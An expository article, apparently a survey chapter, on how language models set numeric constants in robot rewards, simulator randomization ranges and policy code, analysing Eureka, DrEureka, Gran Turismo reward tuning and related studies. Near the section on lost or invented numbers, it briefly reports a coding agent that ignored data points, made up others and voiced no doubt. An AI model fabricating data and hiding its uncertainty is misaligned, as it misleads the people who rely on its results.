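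Freely written code also contains constants that a template would hide, such as the positions of sensor readings in a long list. In an experiment where a person commented on the humanoid's gait, GPT-4 added a penalty for having both feet off the ground. Its code reads entries 54 and 55 of the observation list, but according to the observation code printed for the same robot, those entries are joint forces and the force sensors start at entry 75. The penalty applies only when a reading is exactly zero, so it probably had almost no effect.

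### First drafts and the results of the search

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that it outperformed expert human rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which the detailed results describe Eureka as better than or on par with humans (all nine in one group and 15 of 20 in the other).

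The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which gave them an advantage in the comparison. But Eureka could train on up to 400 candidate rewards per task and select among them with the same fitness function that determined the final score.

These figures are the results of a search, and GPT-4's first drafts were considerably worse. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 rewards ran, but a reward can run even if its constants are badly chosen. On average, the best rewards from the first round performed worse than the human ones, while those from later rounds performed better. Writing 32 first drafts also gave worse results than writing 16 and then 16 revisions, so the improvement didn't come only from having more attempts.

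When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the individual reward terms from the summary and left only the task score, average performance fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks of the first group. The loss was greater for robots with more joints and sensors. A single score can show GPT-4 that a reward is poor, but not that one term is sixty times larger than another.

A newer model still benefits from revision. *DEBATE2CREATE* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 to design both a simulated robot's body and its reward. Designs from five rounds with feedback scored 18% to 35% higher than first drafts alone, with 80 candidates in each case. The feedback also changed the bodies, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from better reward constants. On the original bodies, the final rewards led to scores 4% to 29% higher than the standard rewards did on four of five tasks, and 2% lower on the fifth.

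In the same study, about 97% of the reward programs compiled at the first attempt, but 15.8% of GPT-5.2's candidates for a four-legged robot scored near zero, as did 49.2% of those from the smaller GPT-5-mini. Some of those failures may have come from the robots' bodies. The two models still reached similar final scores because the search keeps only the best candidate, which can hide poor drafts.

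## Leaving reward numbers to a separate search

In Eureka's loop, GPT-4 revised the terms of a reward function and their numbers in the same step. Several later systems split the job. A language model writes the terms, and a separate step chooses the numbers. The reward function then has the form

R(s, a) = w₁ · m₁(s, a; c₁) + w₂ · m₂(s, a; c₂) + … + w_K · m_K(s, a; c_K)

Each m is a term that the model has written, w is its weight, and c stands for the constants inside it, such as a reward temperature or a threshold. An outer loop changes the terms, and an inner loop keeps them fixed while trying different values of w and, in some systems, c. The systems differ most in how they evaluate these values.

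### Four rounds with the same terms

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, show what can happen without the split. They ran Eureka's loop with the model DeepSeek-V3 on the running humanoid and printed the reward function from four successive rounds. The formula never changes:

R = k · v + exp(−c · |v − v̄|)

Here v is the robot's forward speed and v̄ is the average speed of all the simulated copies that train side by side. The second term is there to encourage a steady high speed. The model changed only k and c:

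| Round | k | c | Effect on the reward of running 1 m/s faster than average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.37 | 2.273 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.19 | 0.412 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.29 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 10 | −0.90 | 0.127 |

(A score of 1 equals the human-written reward, and 0 is the result of training on the bare task score. The fourth column is calculated from the code.)

From the second round on, a copy of the robot that outruns the others loses reward. All the copies would gain if they sped up together, but a learning algorithm reinforces actions that earned more than usual, and here those actions kept to the average speed. This probably explains the collapse. The new value of c is described as "increased" in a comment in the second round's code, although it had fallen from 1.0 to 0.5.

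Yang and colleagues report that Eureka's performance got worse during the search in 23% of cases on one group of tasks, and that in 75% of these the model had changed only numbers. They don't report how often it changed only numbers when performance improved. Without that figure, we can't tell whether changing numbers is riskier than changing terms.

### Retuning the weights of a racing car's reward

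A racing game provides the best evidence that poor rewards may contain usable terms. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write rewards for a simulated car that should win races and show good sportsmanship. Sportsmanship has no obvious fitness function, so a vision-language model picked the better of each pair of trained cars, and one of the researchers commented on the winner. Ten independent searches produced final rewards that varied widely in quality. Cars trained with three of them beat GT Sophy, a superhuman driver trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long time.

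Ma and colleagues wanted to know whether the rewards differed in their terms or only in their weights. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the policies saved at regular intervals during one training run and let each drive a lap against 19 other cars. The laps therefore contained both clumsy and skilful driving.
2. They chose a reference, the generated reward that had produced the best car, and calculated its value along these laps. They did the same for every other generated reward.
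3. For each of the others, they adjusted the weights by gradient descent until its values correlated with the reference as closely as possible. The code inside the terms stayed the same.
4. They multiplied all the weights by one constant to bring the values as close as possible to those of the reference. This step is necessary because correlation ignores scale.

After tuning, the average correlation was nearly 1.0, and even rewards that had produced poor drivers came close to the reference. The tuning required no new training runs.

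However, the reference came from the same language model, GPT-4o, which tends to write the same terms each time. All 200 rewards that Ma and colleagues examined discouraged collisions, penalised leaving the track and rewarded progress, and 91% penalised jerky driving. When they used GT Sophy's reward as the reference instead, tuning also raised the correlation, but a clear gap remained. So the result shows that GPT-4o's good and bad rewards differ mainly in their weights. Better terms may exist, although GPT-4o's were good enough to beat GT Sophy with the right weights.

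### A high correlation that did not prevent collisions

Ma and colleagues then retrained cars with the tuned weights from two of the poor searches. One tuned reward produced a better driver. With the other, the car finished in higher positions but collided more, and it did not match the car trained on the reference.

It is tempting to conclude that the second reward had a faulty collision term. That may be true, but Ma and colleagues say only that tuning the weights is not always sufficient, without identifying the cause. Correlation is also a weak test for rare events. Suppose that progress along the track varies with a standard deviation of 1, that the car touches another car in one moment out of a thousand, and that the reference subtracts 5 at each such moment. If collisions are unrelated to progress, a reward that subtracts only 2.5 still has a correlation of 0.997 with the reference.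 A reward with no collision penalty at all has a correlation of 0.988. (These figures are invented, but they show how little a rare penalty affects the result.)

The tuning could also have gone wrong because the laps came from the policies of a single training run. A retrained car may encounter situations missing from those laps, and two rewards that match on the old laps can differ there.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether rewards that resembled GT Sophy's produced better cars. The correlation between resemblance and finishing place was −0.177, which is very weak but in the expected direction, since first place has the lowest number. These cars had received only a fifth of the full training time, so the relationship might be stronger after full training.

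The procedure also can't replace a search for numbers, because it needs a good reward to start with, and anyone who has one can train on it directly. The other systems therefore have to judge their numbers by something else.

### Fitting numbers to rankings

Zeng, Mu and Shao (2024), in *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment*, use the language model to judge behaviour. They mention that when they asked a model why it had set a torso height of 0.3 metres for a moonwalk, it replied that the value was arbitrary. The same number is the default height in the prompts of Language to Rewards, so the model may well have copied it. Zeng and colleagues concluded that a model should be better at judging which of two attempts went better than at naming the right number.

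They instruct the model to make every number an argument of the reward function, so that a program can change the numbers without touching the formula. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It trains the policy with the current numbers and records several attempts.
2. It ranks the attempts by their total reward.
3. It describes the same attempts to the language model in text, using the quantities that the reward measures, and the model ranks them too.
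4. It collects the pairs on which the two rankings disagree, and adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree.
5. It searches for numbers that make the model's preferences more probable, and accepts them only if the disagreement shrinks.

For the fifth step, the probability that the model prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A over B) = exp(β · R_A) / [exp(β · R_A) + exp(β · R_B)]

where R_A and R_B are the total rewards and β sets how consistently the model is assumed to choose the attempt with the higher reward. The formula allows for some wrong answers, which is useful because the model often misranked attempts that differed only slightly.

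In the cup example from the first section, a ranking can correct the swapped weights without determining their exact ratio. With weights of 1 for place and 10 for speed, the circling cup scores 10.1 and the resting cup 1.2. A sensible model would rank the resting cup first, so the search has to change the weights. The resting cup scores higher once the place weight is more than about 1.14 times the speed weight, so ratios of 1.2 and 1,000 both satisfy the ranking. The formula favours a larger gap between the two scores, so the final ratio also depends on the range the search may explore.

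If the rankings agree but the robot still fails, the system asks the language model which number to change and what its new value should be. It uses only the direction of the suggested change, up or down. The search then looks in that direction for a value that introduces no new disagreement.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated manipulation tasks and report that it consistently improved training. The system chooses the numbers using rankings instead of a score, but it still needs a success rate to detect when the robot is failing and to decide when to stop.

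### Letting the model search in smaller steps

A separate number search can still use the language model. In *ERFSL*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) still use GPT-4o to set the weights but give it a narrower task. They test this on a simulated task in which mobile units must meet several requirements, such as providing a service and saving energy. The user states each requirement as a numerical objective, and the model writes one reward term for each.

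Before training, the program calculates typical values of the terms. The model uses these values to propose five sets of weights that bring the terms to the same scale. After training with each set, a second prompt summarises the logs. The model then picks a set as a starting point and decides whether to increase, decrease or fine-tune each weight. The system can also combine two adjusted sets.

| Starting weights | Rounds needed with GPT-4o | Without the log summary | With GPT-4o mini |
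|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled with calculated values | 0.4 | – | – |
| Chosen without them | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Energy weight 500 times too large | 5.2 | 6.4 | 8.6 |

These are averages over five repetitions. In the last row, it would take nine rounds of halving the energy weight to undo the error completely. GPT-4o needed about five rounds, so it must have taken larger steps if the weight had to return to its original value. Each round tries five sets, for a total of about 26 training runs.

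Xie and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Eureka, in which the model received whole reward functions with their logs. The model took small, random steps and tended to raise other weights instead of lowering the energy penalty. How well the same model searched therefore depended on how the researchers framed the job. The first row also suggests that models struggle with first drafts partly because they lack information. Once GPT-4o knew the size of each term, it often met all the requirements without further search.

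*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for numbers less fully. It arranges reward functions in a tree and chooses which branch to develop next by weighing past scores against the value of exploring. Of its five kinds of move, one adds or removes terms, one changes only numbers, and three draw on other reward functions in the tree. In each expansion, two of the eight new functions come from the numbers-only move.

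The language model still picks the new values, and it still confuses increases with decreases. In a printed example, two hands pass an object to a target, and the original reward for closeness is 1 − d/0.5, with a minimum of 0, where d is the object's distance from the target in metres. In the numbers-only move, the model changed 0.5 to 0.3 and described this as "a larger range". The change shrank the range, so an object 0.4 metres from the target went from earning 0.2 to earning nothing.

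Gao and colleagues don't measure the benefit of this move on its own. Their table of combinations groups it with the move that changes terms. With only those two moves, the score was 18% lower on one task and 16% lower on another than with all five.

### Weights from correlation with performance

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the language model's judgement with a measurement. The system keeps a pool of reward terms from one round to the next and gives each term two credits. The first comes from the weights the language model proposes. For the second, the program correlates the term's value during the previous training run with the robot's performance. It also correlates the changes in the two, and allows for a delay between them.

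Suppose that the model gives two terms equal weight, but that their correlations with performance are 0.8 and 0.3. The program turns correlations into shares with the formula

share of term i = exp(r_i / 0.25) / Σ exp(r_j / 0.25)

which gives 0.88 and 0.12. Averaging these with the model's 0.5 and 0.5 gives final weights of 0.69 and 0.31. (The real system also smooths both credits over several rounds.)

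This calculation has two weaknesses. Correlation ignores scale, so a term that ranges from 0 to 100 gets the same credit as the same term scaled to range from 0 to 1, although the larger version affects the total reward a hundred times as much. The language model has to identify the difference and rescale the term. Correlation can also miss a useful term. In Eureka's hand example, the rotation reward stayed almost flat while the number of successes rose tenfold, so this method might have given little credit to the only term that was working.

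Liu and colleagues tested the method by removing the correlation credit and letting DeepSeek-V4-Flash assign the weights alone:

| Task | With both credits | Model's weights only |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot running | 12.47 | 11.68 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.313 | 0.044 |
| Opening a bottle | 0.987 | 0.829 |

On average, the model's weights reached 63.9% of the full system's performance. Most of the loss came from stacking blocks, where even the full system's results varied widely. Its five final training runs averaged 0.313, with a standard deviation of 0.244. The other two losses were 6% and 16%. Performance also fell, to 40.9%, when the older GPT-4o replaced the model in charge, so on these tasks the choice of model mattered more than the weighting method.

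### Bayesian optimisation

Yang and colleagues take the numbers away from the language model almost completely. Their inner loop uses Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for problems in which every trial is expensive. It fits a statistical model to the scores of the settings tried so far. For any untried setting, this model estimates the score and how uncertain the estimate is. The method then chooses the setting θ with the greatest expected improvement,

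EI(θ) = expected value of max(0, f(θ) − f\*)

where f(θ) is the unknown score and f\* is the best score so far. A setting can win because its estimate is high or because it is very uncertain. The system trains a policy with it, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

Yang and colleagues add information from the language model's drafts. A term that appears in few of the 16 drafts gets a high uncertainty U, and the program multiplies the expected improvement by

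exp(−Σ U_j · (θ_j − θ_j\*)²)

where θ\* is the best setting so far. The search therefore keeps the number of a rare term close to its current value and moves more freely for common terms. On one group of tasks, this version needed only 80% of the training runs that ordinary Bayesian optimisation used for comparable or better results.

They print the numbers before and after the search in four cases:

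| Task and round | Numbers before | Numbers after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, round 1 | 1.0 | 1.1134 | 0.929 | 1.165 |
| Hand, round 2 | 1; 0.1 | 1.2642; 0.3145 | 1.583 | 1.882 |
| Humanoid, round 1 | 10; 0.1 | 10.4424; 0.3606 | 1.428 | 2.132 |
| Humanoid, round 2 | 1 | 0.7111 | 2.481 | 2.646 |

The gains range from 7% to 49%, but the first row is a reason for caution. Changing the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1134 alters the reward by at most 0.04 per step, in a function that also gives a bonus of 100 for success. A second temperature changed too, but the code never uses it. Such a small change seems unlikely to raise the score by 25%. As in Eureka's search, some of the gain may be luck, because the system keeps the best of several runs.

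None of the printed numbers changed by more than 0.45. The multiplier may be one reason, since it penalises the absolute size of a change. If the program doesn't rescale the numbers first, the search would have trouble moving even a fairly common term from 10 to 20. It would then refine a reasonable guess but fail to correct an error like the 500-fold one in ERFSL. Several constants in the printed cases also stay as the language model wrote them, including the bonus of 100, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a threshold for falling.

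### What each search costs

The number of training runs matters because each run can be very slow. In Gran Turismo, a full run takes about ten days on a data-centre graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles.

| Method | Training runs | Gain over the model's own numbers | What it needs to judge success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gran Turismo retuning | None to tune, three to test each result | One poor reward improved, another improved only in part | A reward that already works |
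| Self-alignment | Training continues after each change of numbers | Consistent improvement on nine tasks | The model's rankings and a success rate |
| ERFSL | About 26 to correct a 500-fold error | Scaling cut the search from 1.2 rounds to 0.4 | Numerical requirements |
| RF-Agent | 80 or 512, for terms and numbers together | No separate measurement | A task score |
| MLREF | 81, for terms and numbers together | Model's weights alone reached 64% of the full result | A performance curve |
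| Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process | 32 to 58 on average, for terms and numbers together | 7% to 49% in four printed cases | A task score |

The gains can't be compared because the methods use different tasks, models and measures. Every method except the one in the Gran Turismo experiment also needs someone to define success numerically, although self-alignment uses that definition only to detect failure and decide when to stop. If the definition leaves out the robot's speed, using a better optimiser will not improve the choice of speed.

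### Are models worse at numbers than at terms?

Yang and colleagues argue that language models are good at proposing terms and poor at optimising numbers. Their most direct evidence is an experiment that kept the two loops but let the language model choose the numbers in the inner one. With the same number of training runs, the model did worse than Bayesian optimisation on all three groups of tasks. This is a fair comparison of the two search methods, but the model used Eureka's prompts, and ERFSL suggests that a narrower task and better information can make a model's search much more effective.

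The evidence that models choose terms well is weaker. Eureka's drafts included a speed penalty that worked backwards, which no positive weight or temperature could fix. In Yang and colleagues' hand example, new terms raised the score from 1.165 to 1.583, more than either round of tuning did. The humanoid's collapse was also partly due to a badly chosen term. The robot did not need to match the average speed of its copies, and deleting that term would have removed the problem at any value of k. The Gran Turismo result is the strongest evidence that models choose terms well, but the sport is familiar and the researchers had carefully prepared the variable names and comments.

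None of these studies ran the same search on the numbers in a reward written by a human expert while keeping its terms fixed. If the expert's weights improved as much as the model's, the gains would show only that first guesses benefit from tuning. That seems likely to be at least part of the explanation, since engineers also tune their rewards by trial and error. It would still be a good reason to run a numerical search, but not to think that models are unusually bad with numbers. DrEureka compares a language model with numerical optimisers, but on simulator settings, not reward weights.

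## Numbers chosen without a known range

A numerical search needs upper and lower limits, and a language model's first guess often provides at least a rough scale. For simulator settings, even the scale can be unclear. In *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 chose the ranges over which a simulator varies friction, mass, motor strength and ten other properties while a four-legged robot learns to walk. One of these properties is "armature", an inertia added to each joint. Few people could say whether 0.01 or 10 is a sensible value for it, and its name doesn't indicate the scale.

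### How the range finder works

GPT-4 first writes a reward function through Eureka's search, with an added instruction to keep the movements safe and smooth. A learning algorithm uses it to train an initial policy without any randomization. A program then finds limits for each setting:

1. It changes one setting and leaves all the others at their defaults.
2. It tries values of very different sizes and runs the initial policy with each.
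3. It keeps the values at which the policy still succeeds, which for this task means walking at close to 2 metres per second.
4. It returns the smallest and largest of these values as the limits.

Suppose the program shifts the robot's centre of mass by 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 metres in each direction. If the robot still walks at 0.1 and falls at 1, the limits are −0.1 and 0.1 metres. These trial values are invented, but the program did find these limits. The search takes little computation because it involves no further training.

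GPT-4 then receives the limits, decides which settings to vary and chooses a range for each. The table shows six of the 13 settings, with GPT-4's choices from one printed example:

| Setting | Values searched | Limits found | GPT-4's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 |
| Shift of the centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
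| Motor strength (1 = normal) | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 |
| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 |
| Change in gravity | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |

The search narrowed joint friction by a factor of 1,000 but didn't narrow ordinary friction at all.

Testing one setting at a time can miss failures caused by combinations of settings. A robot that can walk with half-strength motors or with 5 extra kilograms may collapse under both conditions at once. The limits also measure only what the initial policy tolerates. GPT-4 has to estimate from general knowledge how far the real robot and floor differ from the simulation.

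### Forward speed on the real robot

GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges. The researchers trained policies on all of them and tested them on a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot dog, on a 5-metre indoor track. They then changed where the ranges came from and kept the reward function the same:

| Source of the ranges | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the measured limits | 1.66 | 4.64 |
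| The measured limits, used in full | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| Human engineers | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| No randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Random draws inside the measured limits | 0.98 | 2.81 |
| GPT-4, given no limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, given the searched values as limits | 0.08 | 0.28 |

In each of the last two rows, 15 of the 16 policies were jerky and dangerous, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. The researchers counted all of these as zero, which is why the average speed is as low as 0.09. The one remaining policy must have run at about 1.4 metres per second in the first of these rows and 1.3 in the second. GPT-4 found workable ranges about once in 16 attempts.

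Comparing 1.66 with 0.09 shows the effect of the measured limits, since the model, task and reward were the same. The last row shows that having some numbers in the prompt is not enough. Those limits looked just like the measured ones, but many were far too wide. GPT-4 did no better with them than with no limits, and not randomizing at all would have been safer.

The robot was much slower with ranges drawn at random within the same measured limits than with GPT-4's ranges, so GPT-4's choices within those limits did help. The evidence that GPT-4's ranges beat the full limits is weaker, because the difference is only 0.23 metres per second and the results with the full limits had a standard deviation of 0.45. Ma and colleagues say narrower ranges should help because very wide ones, especially for friction, teach the robot to push too hard. Consistent with this, they recorded lower torques at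 the real robot's hips with GPT-4's ranges.

Random narrowing was worse than no narrowing, probably because a random range can leave out the normal value. For example, normal motor strength is 1, which is a third of the way from the lower limit of 0.5 to the upper limit of 2. If a program draws both ends of the range at random between these limits, the range has a 44% chance of including 1 (2 × 1/3 × 2/3). Six of the settings have an obvious normal value (motor strength, two controller gains, added mass, centre of mass and gravity), and the chance that all six random ranges include it is about 1%. The ranges in GPT-4's printed example include all six normal values, which alone could explain much of its lead over random narrowing.

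Numerical optimisers, like language models, had trouble finding the right scale. The cross-entropy method repeatedly draws sets of values and moves towards the best. When it started from the simulator's defaults with a variance of 1 for every setting, the robot did not move forward. A typical step was then 1, which is reasonable for friction but 100 times the upper limit for joint friction. When the method started inside the measured limits, the robot reached 1.46 metres per second. With Bayesian optimisation inside the same limits, it reached 1.28 metres per second.

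### Half of whatever the prompt supplies

In GPT-4's printed example, seven of the 13 ranges are exactly half as wide as the limits it received, and the others are between 20% and 67% as wide. The prompt encourages narrower ranges, with advice that they need not cover most of the limits and a warning that more randomization makes learning harder.

GPT-4 writes physical reasons for its choices, and some of them are sound. One is that the small changes in gravity represent minor slopes, and a sideways pull of 0.2 metres per second squared does correspond to a slope of about 1 degree. Its reason for the friction range of 0.5 to 5 is less convincing. The range is meant to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt, but ordinary floors rarely have a friction coefficient much above 1, and wet tiles can be below 0.5.

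GPT-4 seems to have chosen the 5 by halving the 10 in the prompt. In a second task, a robot hand turned a cube. The limits for the hand's friction were again 0 to 10, and GPT-4 again wrote 0.5 to 5. In a third task, the four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball. The limits for its friction were 0.1 to 1, and GPT-4 used exactly those. This isn't a controlled test because the surfaces differ, but GPT-4's choices follow the supplied limits closely.

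Halving a range works when its limits have the right scale. Halving the searched values would move the centre of mass of a small robot by up to 5 metres and raise joint friction to 500 times the highest value that the initial policy could handle. This would explain the dangerous policies, although the printed examples all come from runs with measured limits. A fixed rule that halves each range around the normal value might do as well as GPT-4, but Ma and colleagues did not test one.

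A measured value helps more than limits do. For the cube, the prompt gave limits of 0.01 to 1 kilogram and added that the real cube weighed 0.046 kilograms. GPT-4 chose a range of 0.04 to 0.05 kilograms, about 1% as wide as the limits allowed. In the yoga-ball task, the researchers also told GPT-4 that the simulator's torque values were large and that a penalty on them should have a weight near 0.00001. GPT-4 could not have worked this out from the code, because the torques came from a separate neural network.

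### Could GPT-4 have memorised the ranges?

The simulation code for the walking task was public, so the human engineers' ranges might have been in GPT-4's training data. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's failure when given no limits rules this out, because a model that had memorized good ranges could have written them without help.

This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against simple recall. The researchers had added four settings that the original human design did not vary: joint stiffness, damping, friction and armature. Even a model that recalled the public code perfectly would have had to guess all four, and one bad guess can ruin a policy. Limits in the prompt might also help a model recall values that it can't produce from the names alone. A fairer test would have included only the nine original settings.

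The comparison of ranges also covers only one robot, one task and one model, GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The cube and yoga-ball experiments did not include versions without limits. A newer model may have learned typical values for more of the settings, but it still can't determine from a description how much joint friction a particular trained policy will tolerate. A 2026 coding agent could measure this by writing and running the range finder itself.

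### Numbers lost or invented in policy code

A model can also fail to use a number given in the prompt. In *Forgetful Large Language Models*, Chen and Huang (2023) asked GPT-3.5, Bard and LLaMA-2 to write ten programs each for a robot arm that picks up a 25-millilitre measuring cylinder and pours its contents into a 500-millilitre beaker. The prompt included the dimensions of the objects. Of the 30 programs, 29 contained factual errors, the category for invented values, and none completed the task.

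One printed program makes the 500-millilitre beaker 0.25 metres high with a radius of 0.065 metres, which would give it a capacity of about 3.3 litres. The 1-litre beaker in the prompt's worked example has the same radius, so the model may have copied it. The model also followed the example's format of typing in dimensions as constants.

Telling the models to treat all the supplied information as fact did not solve the problem. Chen and Huang then added a function that looks up an object's dimensions, used it in the worked example and repeated two important constraints in the request. The number of programs with factual errors fell from 29 to 2, and each model completed at least 4 of its 10 attempts. Chen and Huang made these changes together, but the lookup function is the most likely reason for the drop in invented dimensions, since the models no longer had to copy them.

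Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EMOS*, found a different kind of invention in programs by GPT-4o. Their system assigns household tasks to a team of simulated robots, and each robot's agent writes code to check whether an object is within reach. If d is the horizontal distance and h the difference in height, the correct test is

√(d² + h²) ≤ reach

The model usually combined the horizontal distance d and the height h correctly, but sometimes it compared only h with the reach or invented a third coordinate. With d = 0.8 metres, h = 0.5 metres and a reach of 1 metre, the object is 0.94 metres away and the robot can reach it. An invented coordinate of 0.7 metres raises the calculated distance to 1.17 metres, so the robot would reject a task it could do. If the model leaves out d, the robot may accept an object far beyond its reach. The model may have added the extra coordinate because most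 code for distances in space uses three, but here d already combines two of them.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often these errors occurred. When they removed both the robots' measured dimensions and the agents' ability to check reach with code, success fell from 37.8% to 23.6% overall, and from 28.4% to 9.2% on tasks where robots had to rearrange objects on one floor.

The models in these two studies are old, and current ones are probably much better at carrying a number from the prompt into a program. But they still sometimes invent numbers. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a coding agent that had to read experimental measurements off a graph. The agent ignored some data points, made up others and expressed no doubt about the result. The researchers eventually read the graph by hand.

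### Round numbers and anchors

Many of the constants in robot code are round. Of the 26 endpoints in GPT-4's 13 ranges for the walking robot, 20 have at most one non-zero digit, and the other six are multiples of 0.25. But the limits in the prompt were round too, so this example can't show whether the model tends to choose round numbers on its own.

The closest measurement from outside robotics, however, found that some models avoid round numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random whole number. Models trained to follow instructions almost never chose a multiple of 10 between 1 and 100, while the same models before this training chose them about as often as chance would predict. This finding may not carry over to robot constants. Asking for a random number may discourage round answers because they don't look random, and asking for a robot's speed doesn't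 have this effect.

Rounding by itself does limited damage. If a model can write only 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, the nearest choice is off by at most a factor of about 1.6, whereas misjudging the scale of joint friction can put the value off by a factor of 500.

Anchoring on numbers in the prompt could be more serious. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested it with factual quantities. Each prompt contained a number 1.5 times too high or too low and stated that a random-number generator had produced it. Jhang measured the effect as

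index = [ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimates moved in full proportion to it. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.95 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen's estimate after the high number was therefore about 2.2 times its estimate after the low number. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one lowered Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

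The low figures for the best models are encouraging, but GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, which it can rarely do with robot constants. Numbers in camera images may also matter. In *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), numbers placed in pictures shifted the scores that all six tested vision-language models gave the pictures, and explained between 18% and 77% of the variation. A robot that uses such a model to interpret its surroundings could encounter irrelevant numbers on any box or label.

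### What agreement between samples means

An engineer who doubts a constant could ask the model for it ten times and check whether the answers agree. No available measurement shows how much the constants in robot code vary between repeated requests. *Lang2Morph* (2025) provides the closest evidence, from a model that designs robot hands. Three repeated runs produced the same types of grasp and only small differences in shape.

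Agents generally seem to vary more in the values they choose than in the steps they take. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran 19 tasks ten times with each model and found an average consistency of 0.87 for the order of tool calls but 0.69 for their arguments, which were mostly things like search queries and date formats. Outputs also tend to vary more when the prompt contains less information. In *BBOWP-Bench* (2026), models turned written descriptions into optimisation problems. On one task, GPT-5.2's score was identical across three generations with the most informative description, but had a standard deviation of about 0.28 with the two less informative ones.

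Wide disagreement between samples is a warning that the prompt doesn't determine the number. If a robot's speed ranges from 0.1 to 2 metres per second across ten samples, someone should specify it.

Agreement between samples is much harder to interpret. It is good evidence when there is one right answer and many wrong ones, because independent mistakes rarely coincide. That reasoning fails if the model strongly favours one answer. When Ansari asked the instruction-trained version of Gemma 3 4B for a random number from 1 to 30, and started its reply with "Answer:", it gave 17 a probability of over 99.9%. A hundred samples would almost certainly all be 17, although the other 29 numbers are equally valid. The version before this training did not particularly favour 17. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. In *VerilogMonkey* (2025), a study of code for hardware design, every attempt at one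 problem produced exactly the same wrong output.

Asking a different model helps somewhat, because models differ in which numbers they favour. Qwen3-1.7B answers 15 to the same question with a probability of 99.3%. But different models can also favour the same number. When the request was for a number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of Ansari's 33 combinations of instruction-trained model and prompt format.

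A better test is to change details of the robot prompt that shouldn't matter, such as by using different example distances or wider limits, and see whether the model chooses a different constant. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B gave 17 about 79% of the probability when it had to choose a number from 1 to 30. When the range was 1 to 40, only 2% of its sampled answers were 17, though the two figures come from slightly different measurements. GPT-4's friction range seems to have depended on a supplied limit in much the same way.

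A constant that passes this test may still be a stock value from training, such as 10 centimetres for "a bit". For a physical quantity, only a measurement or a trial can show whether the value is right. When GPT-4 had no limits for the walking robot, 15 of its 16 sets of ranges failed, so relying on the majority would have meant discarding the one that worked.

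## Confusions of unit, sign and coordinate frame

A robot can do the wrong thing with a constant even when its value was measured correctly. Each function is written for numbers in a particular unit, measured in a particular direction from a particular starting point. If the language model writes a number that follows a different convention, the robot will move incorrectly even though the code looks normal.

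### Degrees passed as radians

One radian is 180/π degrees, or about 57.3. If a user wants a robot to turn at 10 degrees per second and the program passes 10 to a function that takes radians per second, the robot is told to turn at 573 degrees per second, more than one and a half turns every second. The opposite mistake is to pass 1.57, a quarter turn in radians, to a function that takes degrees. The robot then turns only 1.57 degrees, which can look as if nothing happened.

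A range test catches some of these errors. If a heading must lie between 0 and 2π radians (about 6.28), a heading of 30 degrees entered as 30 fails the test. A heading of 5 degrees entered as 5 passes, but 5 radians is about 286 degrees. If 0 is east and angles increase towards north, the robot would face roughly south instead of slightly north of east.

The test is still useful for headings because, among whole numbers of degrees, only 0 to 6 pass. But some programs wrap large angles into the range instead of rejecting them. The 30 then becomes 4.87 radians, or 279 degrees, and the test can no longer detect the mistake. A turning speed has no natural range, so an engineer has to pick a limit.

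In Language to Rewards, GPT-4 describes the motion in degrees in the first pass, but the functions it calls in the second pass take radians. The function descriptions state the unit, but none of the numbered rules requires GPT-4 to convert. The example code shows the conversion by writing a turning speed of 10 degrees per second as `np.deg2rad(10)` and converting the pitch and roll the same way.

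Yu and colleagues included this example to show the format of an answer, not to teach a particular task. The conversion is part of the format, so a model that copies the pattern and changes the numbers gets the units right. Copying helps here, although it caused trouble with distances in *Code as Policies*.

The penalty for turning speed is the squared error times a weight of 0.1, so a robot that stands still when its target is 10 degrees per second (0.17 radians per second) loses 0.003. Without the conversion, the target would be 10 radians per second and the robot would lose 10, about 3,300 times as much, which would overwhelm the posture terms. A more robust design would convert the angles in ordinary code inside the function, so that no model had to do it.

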